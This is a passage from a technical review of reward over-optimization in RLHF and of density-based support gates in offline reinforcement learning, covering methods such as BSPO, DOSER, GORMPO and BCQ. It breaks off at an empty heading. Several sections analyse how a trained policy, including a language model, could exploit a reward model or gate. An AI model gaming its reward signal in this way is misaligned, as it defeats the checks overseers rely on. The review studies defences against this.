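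$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))}}$$

Training a policy against this reward model can keep raising its score after the responses have started getting worse by the standard the model was meant to capture. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. To measure it cheaply, they usually replace human judgment with a large "gold" reward model, use it to label data for a smaller "proxy" model, and train the policy against the proxy. Cohen and colleagues describe earlier experiments of this kind in which the gold reward rose and then fell, roughly as a quadratic, as the policy moved away from the imitator.

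Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, treat reward over-optimization partly as extrapolation error. A reward model trained on a limited set of responses may overrate responses unlike them. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), therefore checks whether the reward model's training data support a response, whereas a KL penalty measures distance from the initial policy. A response can be far from the initial policy but well represented in the reward data, or the reverse.

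BSPO estimates support with the same network that predicts the reward. Dai and colleagues keep the language model's next-token output, which they train to predict the tokens in the reward data, and add a score output, which they train to predict preferences. A token counts as supported if its estimated probability exceeds $\varepsilon = 0.0001$.

The gate then enters the value estimates. In its Q-function form, the backup is

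$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } \hat\pi_\beta(a|s) > \varepsilon \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Q_{\min}$ is a value below anything the policy could otherwise expect. An unsupported token cannot compensate for its low probability with a high estimated reward, as it could under a KL penalty. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact support and exact values, repeated improvement converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. Their implementation applies the same idea to a network that estimates the value of the text so far.

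They first checked whether the support estimate was informative by pairing responses from three runs of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with responses from the initial model. When the responses contained only supported tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of pairs. When they contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to between 58% and 62%, where chance is 50%. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training continued. So the gate identified responses on which the reward model was less reliable, at least for policies that had not trained against the gate.

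In the main experiments, a gold model with 8 billion parameters labeled 30,000 examples to train proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies and ended higher than with any of the five other methods. Those methods included a KL penalty and two ways of combining four reward models, and most of them eventually lost gold reward while their proxy reward rose. BSPO also kept improving at distances from the initial policy where the KL penalty had begun to fail.

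A gold model may be more consistent than people. Dai and colleagues therefore ran another test with a reward model trained on an existing preference dataset, and had GPT-4o, a larger language model, judge the responses in place of people. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of the initial model. The "worst of four" method trains the policy on the lowest score from four reward models.

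| Training steps | PPO | Worst of four | BSPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79 | 50.8% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| 158 | 46.8% | 51.8% | 61.5% |

BSPO also outperformed the other methods when Dai and colleagues corrupted 15% of the labels for the proxy, although every method earned less gold reward. Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well, while 0.0000001 and 0.001 both slowed improvement. Dai and colleagues suggest that the lowest threshold admitted some unsupported tokens and that the highest rejected some supported ones.

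### Could a policy exploit the token gate?

Dai and colleagues did not test whether a policy could learn to exploit BSPO's support estimate. They report that the number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low throughout BSPO's training, but they counted these tokens with the same estimator the policy had trained against, as in the SPOT study. The gold reward is better evidence because it does not depend on the estimator. It rose steadily, which suggests that any exploitation was not serious in these runs, though longer training or a stronger optimizer might produce more.

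Exploitation seems possible for two reasons. The support estimate and the reward come from one network, so an unfamiliar response could cause errors in both at once. The gate also judges each token separately. A threshold of 0.0001 accepts any token with a higher probability than that, but sets no minimum for the probability of the whole response. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, passes at every step even though its overall probability is $10^{-300}$.

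The silent teacher illustrates the danger. Its 10-nat budget for a whole conversation would cover only one token at BSPO's threshold, if the policy chose that token with certainty. A token gate using Mixtral's probabilities would therefore have accepted nearly all of the teacher's shift to silence. BSPO fits its probabilities to the reward data, which might make silence less likely, but once a few unusual tokens have passed, the estimator conditions on them when it scores the next one.

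Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the reward data may support no response to some unfamiliar prompts. The gate could reject every next token only if the estimator spread its probability over at least 10,000 tokens, which a fluent language model rarely does. For most unfamiliar prompts, the gate would therefore accept at least one continuation that the reward model has no sound basis for scoring.

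## Changing the estimator: better densities, state checks and look-ahead

A more accurate behavior model should remove some of a gate's false acceptances at logged states. It doesn't help at unlogged states unless the score also reflects how familiar the state is, and it cannot detect when a well-supported action leads to a state the log does not cover. Researchers have proposed fixes for all three problems, and in a few experiments they trained policies against the modified estimator.

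### More accurate conditional densities

Zhang and colleagues' flow-based method, CPED, removes the gap between an autoencoder's ELBO and its log-density. Gao and colleagues' method, Only Support Constraint, uses a diffusion model, which can represent separate groups of actions such as the two insulin protocols. Both methods target errors at logged states.

*Beyond Penalization* allows a rough test of whether the autoencoder's errors matter for returns. Its algorithm, DOSER, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to an action, and a diffusion model $D_\theta$ then estimates the original action. The score is the size of the mistake:

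$$\mathcal{E}_a(s,a) = \|a - D_\theta(a+\sigma\epsilon,\,\sigma,\,s)\|$$

This equals $\sigma$ times the error in the predicted noise, so it is close to the score that Gao and colleagues use.

In one of the paper's tests, where the support is known, an agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 in steps between −1 and 1. The logged step is the optimal one plus uniform noise of at most 0.05 in one dataset and 0.5 in the other. The diffusion score separated supported from unsupported steps at every position, while an autoencoder's reconstruction error did so less reliably. The paper shows the result in heat maps without counting false acceptances, and the test did not use a trained policy. On logs from simulated robots, the diffusion score again detected outside actions better than the autoencoder.

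The returns barely reflect this improvement. With its other features switched off, DOSER gives the same penalty to every action its diffusion model places outside the data. An earlier method, SVR, does the same with an autoencoder. Over the same nine locomotion logs, the stripped-down DOSER averaged 91.6 and SVR 91.4. DOSER's training procedure partly follows SVR's, but the methods differ in other details and the SVR scores come from earlier publications, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, if the diffusion model is a much better detector on these logs, the policies gained almost nothing from it. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a gate detects support.

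A detector can also rank actions well but have a threshold that lets unsupported actions through. The paper took 5,000 logged robot actions, added Gaussian noise to each, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the logged actions' scores.

| Noise scale | AUROC | Altered actions that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.964 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 0.998 | 3% |
| 5.0 | 1.000 | 0% |

Some of the mildly altered actions may still be within the support, so the 42% may overstate the false acceptance rate. But a policy could choose any of the unsupported actions that passed, so the problem is further from solved than an AUROC of 0.964 suggests. The last row is an easy test because the robots' commands lie between −1 and 1.

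### Densities that include the state

A gate that scores states and actions jointly can refuse every action at an unlogged state. The algorithm in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, CORMPO, uses a kernel density estimate. This places a small bump of width $h$ on each logged pair and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h\big((s,a)-(s_i,a_i)\big)$$

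If a kernel estimate uses Gaussian bumps and the nearest logged pair is at distance $d$, every term in the sum is at most $K_h(0)\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}$, and so is the average. Any pair that passes a fixed threshold must therefore lie within a fixed distance of a logged pair. This means an optimizer cannot find a falsely accepted region far from the data, like the one around a dose of 4.0 in the earlier example. The weak point is now the definition of distance. If $h$ is too large, the gate accepts pairs that are near the data by this measure but differ in ways that matter, and if $h$ is too small, it rejects almost everything new.

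CORMPO changes the reward at each step to $r(s,a) - \lambda\big(\tau - \log\hat p(s,a)\big)$, where $\tau$ is a log-density threshold set at a percentile of the data. The added term is a penalty below the threshold and a bonus above it, so a state-action pair with ten times the threshold density adds about $2.3\lambda$ to the reward at every step. Training therefore pushes the policy toward higher density estimates even among actions that are already well supported, which makes the result depend more on the estimator's accuracy. The bonus also weakens CORMPO's performance guarantee by $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest bonus available.

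Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, drop the bonus and replace the kernel estimate with a choice of generative models. Their algorithm, GORMPO, trains the policy mostly on artificial experience from a learned model of the environment, which is one of the ways that unlogged states enter training. For each artificial step with predicted reward $\hat r$ and predicted next state $\hat s'$, the policy receives

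$$\tilde r = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\tanh\Big(\max\big\{\tau - \log\hat p(\hat s',a),\,0\big\}\Big)$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the first percentile of log-densities on validation data, so about 1% of ordinary pairs incur a penalty. The tanh keeps the penalty below $\lambda$, which helps because different estimators' scores have very different scales. But the penalty barely increases far from the data, like the nearly step-shaped penalty of Gao and colleagues. It is $0.76\lambda$ for a pair one nat below the threshold and already $0.995\lambda$ for a pair three nats below.

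Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that the pair $(\hat s',a)$ leaves out the current state. This could matter in their main application, which uses data from 379 patients on a pump that supports the heart. The policy chooses among eight pump levels, usually to reduce support as the patient recovers. A low pump level followed by stable blood pressure is familiar from recovered patients. If the policy cuts the pump to a low level while a patient is still very sick, and the learned model wrongly predicts stable pressure, the predicted pair would look familiar and the gate would pass it.

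The state can also dominate the score, leaving the action with little influence. Each pair in the pump data consists of 73 numbers, 72 of which describe the state. Suppose, as an idealization, that all 73 are independent standard Gaussians. The first-percentile threshold then corresponds to a squared distance from the mean of about 104, and an average state contributes 72 of that. With such a state, the pump level could be 5.7 standard deviations from its mean before the pair fell below the threshold. Real readings depend on one another, and a good model can learn how the pump level varies with them, so the actual margin may be much smaller. But a designer who adds the state to the score should check that the gate still responds to the action.

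### Policies trained against five estimators

Tumay and colleagues asked whether better detection leads to better policies. They fitted a kernel estimate, a variational autoencoder, a normalizing flow (RealNVP), a diffusion model and a continuous-time flow to the same data, tested each as a detector, and then trained policies against each.

The detection tests used recorded states and actions with added noise whose mean was shifted. The policy tests used three medium-expert robot logs with between 22% and 27.5% of the rows removed. These rows came from one region of action size and reward, to imitate the gaps in medical data. The table shows average scores over three random seeds for MOBILE with the density penalty added. MOBILE already penalizes disagreement among learned models of the environment.

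| Estimator | Running robot | Hopping robot | Walking robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (MOBILE alone) | 104.0 | 95.2 | 116.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 106.0 | 113.0 | 117.0 |
| RealNVP flow | 104.6 | 95.5 | 118.0 |
| Diffusion model | 103.0 | 113.0 | 117.0 |
| Continuous-time flow | 104.8 | 112.9 | 49.2 |

The autoencoder was the best detector on the running robot, and RealNVP was the best on the walking and hopping robots. Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally yields better policies, except where the environment is hard to predict. The table only weakly supports this. The best detector also produced the best policy on the running and walking robots, but by about one point each time. On the hopping robot, the policy trained with RealNVP scored 17.5 points below the one trained with the diffusion model, which had the poorest detection results and gave nearly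 the same likelihoods to ordinary and altered data. Even that difference is uncertain, because the RealNVP runs had a standard deviation of about 30, roughly what one failed run in three would produce.

The diffusion model's success on the hopping robot probably has little to do with detecting support. Tumay and colleagues suggest its likelihoods were so low that the penalty stayed near its maximum. A nearly uniform penalty cannot distinguish one artificial step from another, but it makes artificial experience look worse than logged experience, which might be enough to keep the policy cautious.

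On the pump data, the opposite happened. The penalties from the autoencoder and the diffusion model stayed at zero during training, and the resulting policies kept patients less stable than the policy trained with the continuous-time flow. Yet in detection tests on the same data, all the estimators performed close to the best one. Tumay and colleagues say that these two failed to penalize the policy enough to avoid unsafe actions. If so, detectors that handled artificial noise well failed on the experience the policy generated. It is also possible that the generated experience did stay within the data and the policies were poor for other reasons. An independent count of nearby logged examples would have distinguished these explanations, but the paper does not report one.

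The patient outcomes also come from a simulator, a neural network trained on historical patient data. Its predictions are least reliable when the simulated patient resembles few patients in that data, so it could fail in the same cases as the gate.

The diffusion results also seem to conflict with those for DOSER, where a diffusion model was the better detector, but the two papers compute different scores. DOSER measures how well the model restores a single noisy action, while GORMPO adds up terms of a likelihood bound over a small sample of noise levels. Tumay and colleagues suggest that using only a small sample may have caused the poor separation. Calling a gate "a diffusion model" is therefore not specific enough to identify it, since the same kind of model can be a good or bad detector depending on how the score is computed.

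A density penalty can also worsen the results of a method that already works. In the table, the continuous-time flow reduced the walking robot's score from 116.0 to 49.2, with a standard deviation of about 41. On the complete medium log for the hopping robot, MOBILE scored between 93.6 and 104.0 with the three estimators that Tumay and colleagues tried, below its published score of 107.0.

### What the GORMPO guarantee requires

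Tumay and colleagues prove that a policy's true return is at least its return in the penalized model minus

$$\frac{\gamma c\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}} + \lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{density}} + \epsilon_{\text{reward}}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the environment model's error even on familiar pairs, $\epsilon_{\text{reward}}$ bounds the error in predicted rewards, and $c$ is the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. $\epsilon_{\text{density}}$ bounds the error in the estimated log-density at every state and action. A single false island makes this error very large, although the tanh caps its effect at $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$. According to the paper, this error cannot be measured on its datasets because the true density is unknown.

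The proof also sets the penalty weight to $\lambda = \gamma c\,C$, where $C$ is the rate at which the environment model's error grows as pairs become less familiar. In the experiments, Tumay and colleagues instead tried six values in the simulator. For the pump data, rewards lie between −2 and 2 and $\gamma = 0.99$, so $\gamma c = 198$. The chosen weights of 0.1 to 0.4 correspond to a $C$ of at most about 0.002, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. At that rate, the environment model would be almost as accurate on the least familiar pairs as on familiar ones, so a density penalty would hardly be needed. The guarantee could still hold with a large $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, but it would be very weak.

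### Sorting unsupported actions by their predicted outcome

DOSER instead uses a state model to try to readmit good actions that a gate would lose by rejecting every unsupported action. It fits one diffusion model to actions given states and another to the states alone. When the policy proposes an action that the first model places outside the data, a learned model of the environment predicts the next state. DOSER labels the action beneficial if the state model places the predicted state inside the data and that state's estimated value is at least as high as that of the state reached by the best supported action. It labels all other unsupported actions detrimental.

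The labels set the targets for the Q-function. A detrimental action gets the lowest value possible in the environment, $R_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. A beneficial action gets

$$\eta\Big(Q(s,a^*) + V(s'_a) - V(s'_{a^*})\Big)$$

where $a^*$ is the best of ten actions sampled from the behavior model, $s'_a$ and $s'_{a^*}$ are the predicted next states, and $\eta = 0.9$.

The factor $\eta$ is meant to make the target conservative, but it raises the target when values are negative, as they always are in the insulin example. If the best supported dose has a value of −100 and an unsupported dose leads to an equally good next state, the unsupported dose gets a target of −90 and looks better. *Beyond Penalization* gives a proof that the target cannot exceed $Q(s,a^*)$ plus $\eta$ times the difference in next-state values, but one step replaces $\eta Q$ with $Q$, which is valid only if $Q$ is not negative.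 The target also omits the immediate reward of the unsupported action, so it overvalues an action that has a low immediate reward but leads to a good state.

Across the nine locomotion logs, the uniform penalty averaged a score of 91.6. Penalizing only detrimental actions raised the average to 92.1, and adding the targets for beneficial ones raised it to 93.2. The closest competing method, A2PR, averaged 93.0. Sorting actions therefore helped only slightly on average, but it raised the score from 58.8 to 63.0 on the most varied log of the running robot.

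Sorting makes the gate depend on more learned models. The policy benefits if the environment model wrongly predicts a good next state, if the state model wrongly classifies it as familiar, or if the value network overestimates its value. In one ablation, the researchers stopped training the environment model after 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of 100,000, and returns fell on both running-robot logs. On one of them, sorting with a poorly trained model could do worse than the uniform penalty, which uses no sorting.

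Two other results are less informative than they look. The Q-function gave beneficial actions higher values than detrimental ones, but its training targets were already higher for beneficial actions. The paper also reports that the policy trained on the running robot's medium-expert log had the lowest share of actions inside the data, and attributes this to the log's narrow range of behavior. However, the threshold for that log was the 80th percentile of logged scores, compared with the 99th for the other two logs, so even a perfect copy of the behavior policy would have had about 20% of its actions labeled as outside the data.

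### Looking past the next state

Jiang and colleagues' Density-Aware Safety Perception favors actions whose predicted outcomes have high density in the data. This addresses drift because it can both keep a policy in familiar states and steer it back if it leaves them. But a familiar next state can still be unsafe if every path from it leads away from the data.

Kang and colleagues designed Lyapunov density models for this case. They illustrate it with an agent that can take either of two actions, both common in the data. Action 1 leads only to rare states, while action 2 lets the agent stay among common ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that action 1 has a density of 0.6 and leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.05, while action 2 has a density of 0.4 and leads to a state where the agent can keep taking actions of density 0.4. A gate with a threshold of 0.3 accepts both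 actions now. If the agent takes action 1, the gate will reject every action at the next step, when it is too late to choose action 2 instead.

A Lyapunov density model replaces the current density with the lowest density that the agent will have to pass through, assuming that it chooses the best route. Let $E(s,a) = -\log P(s,a)$, where $P$ is the joint density of the data, so that rare pairs have a high $E$. If taking $a$ in $s$ leads to the state $f(s,a)$, the backup is

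$$\mathcal{T}G(s,a) = \max\Big\{E(s,a),\ \min_{a'}\gamma\,G\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}$$

The minimum picks the best action at the next state, and the maximum keeps the worst density along the route. Starting from $G = E$ with $\gamma = 1$, one backup gives these values.

| Action | $E$ now | Lowest $E$ at the next state | $G$ | Verdict at $-\log 0.3 = 1.20$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.51 | 3.00 | 3.00 | reject |
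| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | accept |

If the trap were ten steps away, it would take ten backups to reveal it. With $\gamma$ below 1, distant traps also count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a density of $e^{-10}$ a hundred steps ahead has the same effect as a density of about $e^{-3.7}$ now, so the discount can hide the slow drift that the method should prevent.

The guarantee holds because $G(s,a)$ is never below $E(s,a)$ and, after any pair, some next action has a $G$ no higher than that pair's. If the agent takes an action with $G \le -\log c$, some action at the next state also satisfies this limit. The agent therefore never runs out of accepted actions as long as it always chooses from them, and every pair it visits has a density of at least $c$ because $E \le G$.

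How much the look-ahead excludes depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues show this with a simple system that spirals away from its center unless a controller pushes it back. When the logged actions were random and centered on zero, the densest region of data contained mostly weak actions, and the agent could stay in that region only if it started from a small set of states. When the log came from a noisy stabilizing controller, the look-ahead kept most of the dense region. This would be encouraging for the insulin log, since the PID controller also pushes glucose toward a target.

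### A guarantee relative to the density model

The proof uses the true density and assumes a deterministic environment. In practice, a flow model estimates the density, so the guarantee applies to the flow's scores instead of the data. If the flow assigns a density above $c$ to an unsupported action, a perfect Lyapunov model built on it will accept a route that uses that action.

The backup also selects for such errors, because the minimum over $G$ favors actions whose density the model overestimates, just as the maximum in Q-learning favors overestimated values. Suppose that the state after action 1 has 100 possible actions, each with a true density of 0.05, and that the model's log-density errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimated density among them will be about 0.6 on average. If the same happens at the states that follow, $G$ for action 1 falls from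 3.00 to about 0.5, and the gate accepts action 1, which leads into the trap.

The practical algorithm searches harder for low-$G$ actions than this. Kang and colleagues train a network, with the same kind of training used for ordinary policies, to output the action with the lowest $G$ at each state, and the backup uses those actions. An error at one state can then make every route to that state look safe. Their tests on the one-legged robot don't show how often such errors occurred.

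### Taking the lowest of several scores

A designer can apply the pessimistic imitator's rule to a gate by fitting several density estimators, with different initial weights or different parts of the log, and using the lowest score. This is meant to catch errors specific to one model, including collapsed variance at unlogged states. For example, two cloned Gaussians for a robot joint might both have a standard deviation of 0.2 at an unlogged state, but means of −0.5 and 0.5. A gate using either model alone would accept 40% of commands at the earlier threshold of 0.27. A gate using the lower of the two densities would accept none, because that density is highest halfway between the means, where it is only about 0.09. If both models became uniform instead, the gate would still accept every command.

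When a policy is optimized against several estimators, their shared errors limit how much combining them helps. Suppose that each of five estimators wrongly accepts 1% of unsupported actions. If their errors were independent, all five would accept the same unsupported action only once in ten billion. But if the log causes all five to wrongly accept the same 0.1% of unsupported actions, the combined rate is at least 0.1%, and adding more estimators that share this error cannot lower that minimum. As the best-of-$N$ example showed, a policy that searches enough candidates will probably find one of these shared errors.

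Using the lowest score also rejects more supported actions. With five estimators whose log-density errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $e$, the lowest score is on average $1.16e$ below the true log-density. A designer has to recalibrate the threshold on the combined score, which removes some of the protection.

The DOSER experiments tested ensembles of five environment models instead of five density estimators. In the navigation task, these models often agreed on steps outside the data, so their disagreement was a poor detector of such steps. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of separating lack of data from randomness. A simpler possibility is that all five networks learned to add the step to the current position, which is presumably how the next position is determined, and so predicted unlogged steps correctly. An action can be absent from the log and still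 have a predictable outcome, so agreement about outcomes does not establish support for the action.

In a second experiment, the researchers used the ensemble as an extra gate. DOSER used a predicted next state only if the five predictions varied less than the 99th percentile of variation on the log, and otherwise labeled the action detrimental. The gate filtered out fewer than 5% of actions and did not noticeably improve returns on the running robot. The researchers think this suggests that the environment model generalizes well, though they say five models may be too few. The result would also be the same if all five models made the same mistake, because their predictions would still agree.

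### Training on deliberately found negatives

Maximum likelihood uses only logged actions, so it never directly compares them with the unsupported actions that a policy might choose. Training on negative examples adds that comparison. Suppose that a classifier sees equal numbers of logged actions and negatives drawn from a distribution $b(a|s)$. With unlimited data, its best estimate of the probability that an action came from the log is

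$$D(s,a) = \frac{\pi_\beta(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s) + b(a|s)}$$

The result depends on where the negatives come from. Uniform negatives cover the whole action range but seldom land in a small region that the model wrongly accepts. In CPED's training, a second network treats the flow's own samples as negatives. If the flow puts 1% of its probability on a region of unsupported doses, about one sample in a hundred will come from there, and the second network can learn to reject them. But a policy following a gradient may still reach unsupported regions that the flow almost never samples.

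Negatives from the policy itself would target the errors that matter most. An engineer could train a policy against the gate, label its unsupported choices as negatives, retrain the estimator and repeat. The labeling is difficult because a good policy also chooses supported actions. Suppose that at states that follow the common insulin protocol, the policy's doses cluster around 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If all its doses count as negatives, the classifier gives a dose of 1.2 only about a 6% chance of coming from the log, even though about 48,000 doses in a log of a million such decisions lie within 0.02 of 1.2.

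So the labels need evidence from outside the estimator, such as a count of similar logged decisions or a clinician's judgment. Even with correct labels, one round of negatives corrects only the errors that one policy found. Retraining also changes the estimator elsewhere, and the next policy will exploit whatever errors the new version has. Neither the GORMPO nor the DOSER experiments included repeated rounds of policy training and estimator retraining. Their detection tests used added noise, actions with a known support or data from another log, rather than actions chosen by a policy trained against the gate.

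## Limiting the policy's search and testing the gate under it

A policy can exploit a gate's errors only if its search reaches them, so a designer can limit the search instead of changing the estimator. Some methods let the policy choose only among actions that a behavior model generates, and others train it only on logged actions. Because these limits mostly apply at logged states, the designer still needs to test the gate against an optimized policy and decide what happens when the gate rejects an action.

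### Choosing among sampled actions

Fujimoto and colleagues' BCQ draws $n$ actions from a conditional variational autoencoder. A second network shifts each action by at most $\Phi$ in every component, and the policy takes the shifted action with the highest estimated value. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, BCQ amounts to imitating the log. As $n$ grows and $\Phi$ approaches the width of the action range, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, including its extrapolation error.

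The shifts let BCQ reach good actions without drawing a very large number of samples. But the shifting network is trained to follow the gradient of the estimated value, so a small gradient search starts from each candidate, and BCQ does not check the density of the action where that search ends. BCQ matched or beat the behavior policy in every simulated robot task, using the same settings throughout. One log came from an expert policy that acted at random 30% of the time and added heavy noise to its other actions.

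Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, removed the shifting network, which leaves the number of candidates $N$ as the main control on the search. Their backup is

$$\mathcal{T}^N Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,\mathbb{E}_{a'_1,\dots,a'_N\sim\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot|s')}\Big[\max_i Q(s',a'_i)\Big]$$

With $N = 1$, this evaluates the behavior model itself. As $N$ grows, the Q-values rise toward those of the best policy within the model's support. For tabular problems, Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that a larger $N$ never gives a worse policy. The proof uses exact Q-values and treats every action the model generates as supported, so it excludes the two errors that make a large $N$ dangerous.

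$N$ is also a convenient measure of optimization pressure. If the samples are independent and never tie in estimated value, always taking the best of $N$ gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the generator is

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

whatever the Q-function. That is 0.8 nats for 5 candidates, 2.5 for 32 and 5.0 for 400. These amounts are per decision. An insulin policy that picked the best of five doses 480 times a day would accumulate about 390 nats a day, so even a small $N$ allows a large departure from the behavior model over a whole run.

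### Returns as the number of candidates grows

Ghasemipour and colleagues tried seven values of $N$ from 5 to 400 on logs from simulated robots. On some logs, returns rose with $N$, as the theorem predicts. On the medium-expert logs, returns were high for small $N$ and tended to fall as $N$ increased. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest value errors may be responsible, since a small $N$ makes each update less likely to include an unsupported action with an inflated value.

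The training runs weaken this explanation. On the running robot, policies with a large $N$ were still improving when training stopped. On the hopping robot, larger training batches mostly fixed the problem. The walking robot's returns rose and then collapsed, but the same happened with BCQ and most settings of another method. A search that finds unsupported actions could still explain the falling returns, but they do not show how often it found them.

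The choice of generator had a clearer effect. The standard EMaQ generator divides each action component into bins and samples the components in sequence. Replacing it with a variational autoencoder lowered EMaQ's returns considerably, and they no longer rose steadily with $N$ on any log. Yet returns were almost identical when actions were sampled directly from either generator, without taking the maximum. This is probably because rare bad samples barely affect a generator's average performance, while a maximum over many samples can select them repeatedly.

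The policy may not need to search much. With only five candidate actions, EMaQ improved considerably on the behavior model in almost all of the locomotion tests.

### Candidates inherit the generator's errors

*Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) presents SfBC (selecting from behavior candidates), which uses a diffusion model as the generator and chooses among 32 candidate actions when the policy acts. Chen, Lu and colleagues did not vary the number of candidates, but they replaced the generator while keeping the rest of the method. The table gives average scores on nine locomotion logs and six mazes.

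| Generator | Locomotion | Mazes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion model | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| Gaussian | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| Variational autoencoder | 70.9 | 59.7 |

The diffusion model did best on both groups, while the order of the other two depended on the task. Like the EMaQ experiments, this comparison measured returns and did not count unsupported candidates.

None of these methods later removes unsupported candidates. If those candidates have inflated values, a larger $N$ therefore makes the policy more likely to choose one, as in the earlier best-of-$N$ example.

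The selection step can create an unsupported action by averaging supported ones. On the locomotion tasks, Chen and colleagues average the four candidates with the highest estimated values, which they found makes performance more stable. In the example with two insulin protocols, those four could be two doses of 1.0 and two of 3.0. Their average is 2.0, which falls in the gap where there are almost no logged doses.

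### Searching in the generator's hidden space

*PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) trains the policy to choose the autoencoder's hidden variable $z$, which the decoder turns into an action. By default, each component of $z$ must stay between −2 and 2, within two standard deviations of the prior's mean. Within those limits, the policy can pick a rare action as easily as a common one, and training never uses a density score. In one test, a physical robot had to slide along the edge of a cloth. The policy was trained on a log of about 7,000 steps of earlier practice and five expert demonstrations, and it did about as well as the expert.

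The limit on $z$ still allows combinations of values that the prior almost never produces. If $z$ has 12 components, all of them exceed 1.5 in only about one of every $10^{14}$ draws from the prior, so the decoder has probably had no training on such values. But a policy that chooses $z$ by gradient search can select them at every decision. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a larger limit may produce actions outside the data. They used a limit of 0.5 instead of 2 on two logs where 0.5 gave the best returns.

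PLAS can also include a shifting network like BCQ's, which lets the policy move a limited distance away from the data. The table shows scores on the medium logs for different maximum shifts, with actions ranging from −1 to 1.

| Robot | No shift | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopping | 32.9 | 35.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Walking | 44.6 | 64.8 | 66.9 | 62.1 | 39.2 |
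| Running | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 40.4 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the declines to value errors at state-action pairs outside the data. A shift of 0.2 ruined the hopping robot's policy, helped the walking robot's and hardly affected the running robot's. A shift of 0.05 raised all three scores, but the robots differed in how much further the policy could go before its returns fell. A designer with only logged data could not have run these comparisons.

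### Training only on logged actions

Implicit Q-learning, the IQL of the earlier comparisons, avoids generated actions altogether while it learns values. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of logged actions by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

and then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q(s,a)$. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V(s)$ is the average value of the logged actions. A larger $\tau$ penalizes underestimates more heavily and moves $V(s)$ toward the best of them. For example, if 90% of the logged actions at a state have value 0 and 10% have value 10, the average is 1, but $V(s)$ is 5 for $\tau = 0.9$ and about 9.2 for $\tau = 0.99$.

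In continuous problems, the same state rarely recurs, so $V(s)$ reflects actions logged at states that the network treats as similar. The network can therefore wrongly treat an action as available at one state because it was logged at a neighboring one. Its generalization can cause this error even though the method has no explicit gate.

Implicit Q-learning fits its policy to the logged actions by weighted regression, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated values. Chen and colleagues point out that a policy with a single peak can choose actions that don't appear in the log. They built a task in which a car starts between two endpoints and earns the same reward for reaching either one in time, so full throttle in either direction is best. When the log contained trips in both directions, implicit Q-learning scored 15.7 out of 100, because a Gaussian fitted to both directions puts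 its mean in the middle. It scored 100 when the log contained trips in only one direction, and SfBC scored 100 in both cases.

The supported trust-region optimization of Mao and colleagues also fits each new policy to logged actions. The weight on a logged action includes the ratio $\pi_k(a|s)/\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)$, where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the estimated behavior density. Dividing by this density keeps actions from dominating just because they are common. If the model understates an action's density tenfold, that action gets ten times the proper weight. This error is less dangerous than a false acceptance because the overweighted action's outcome is in the log.

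The methods differ in when they need the behavior model:

| Method | Behavior model in training | Behavior model in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BCQ, EMaQ, SfBC | Generates actions at logged states | Generates actions at the current state |
| PLAS | Decodes the policy's choices at logged states | Decodes its choice at the current state |
| Implicit Q-learning | Not used | Not used |
| Supported trust region | Scores logged actions | Not used |

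None of these methods checks whether the current state is in the log. At an unlogged state, a generator's samples are extrapolations, so a policy that chooses among five samples is choosing among five extrapolated actions. A policy trained with implicit Q-learning also outputs an action at every state, although training constrained it only at logged states. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a tabular form of BCQ does at least as well as the behavior policy in a deterministic environment, but only for episodes that start from a state in the log.

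### Setting a threshold from held-out actions

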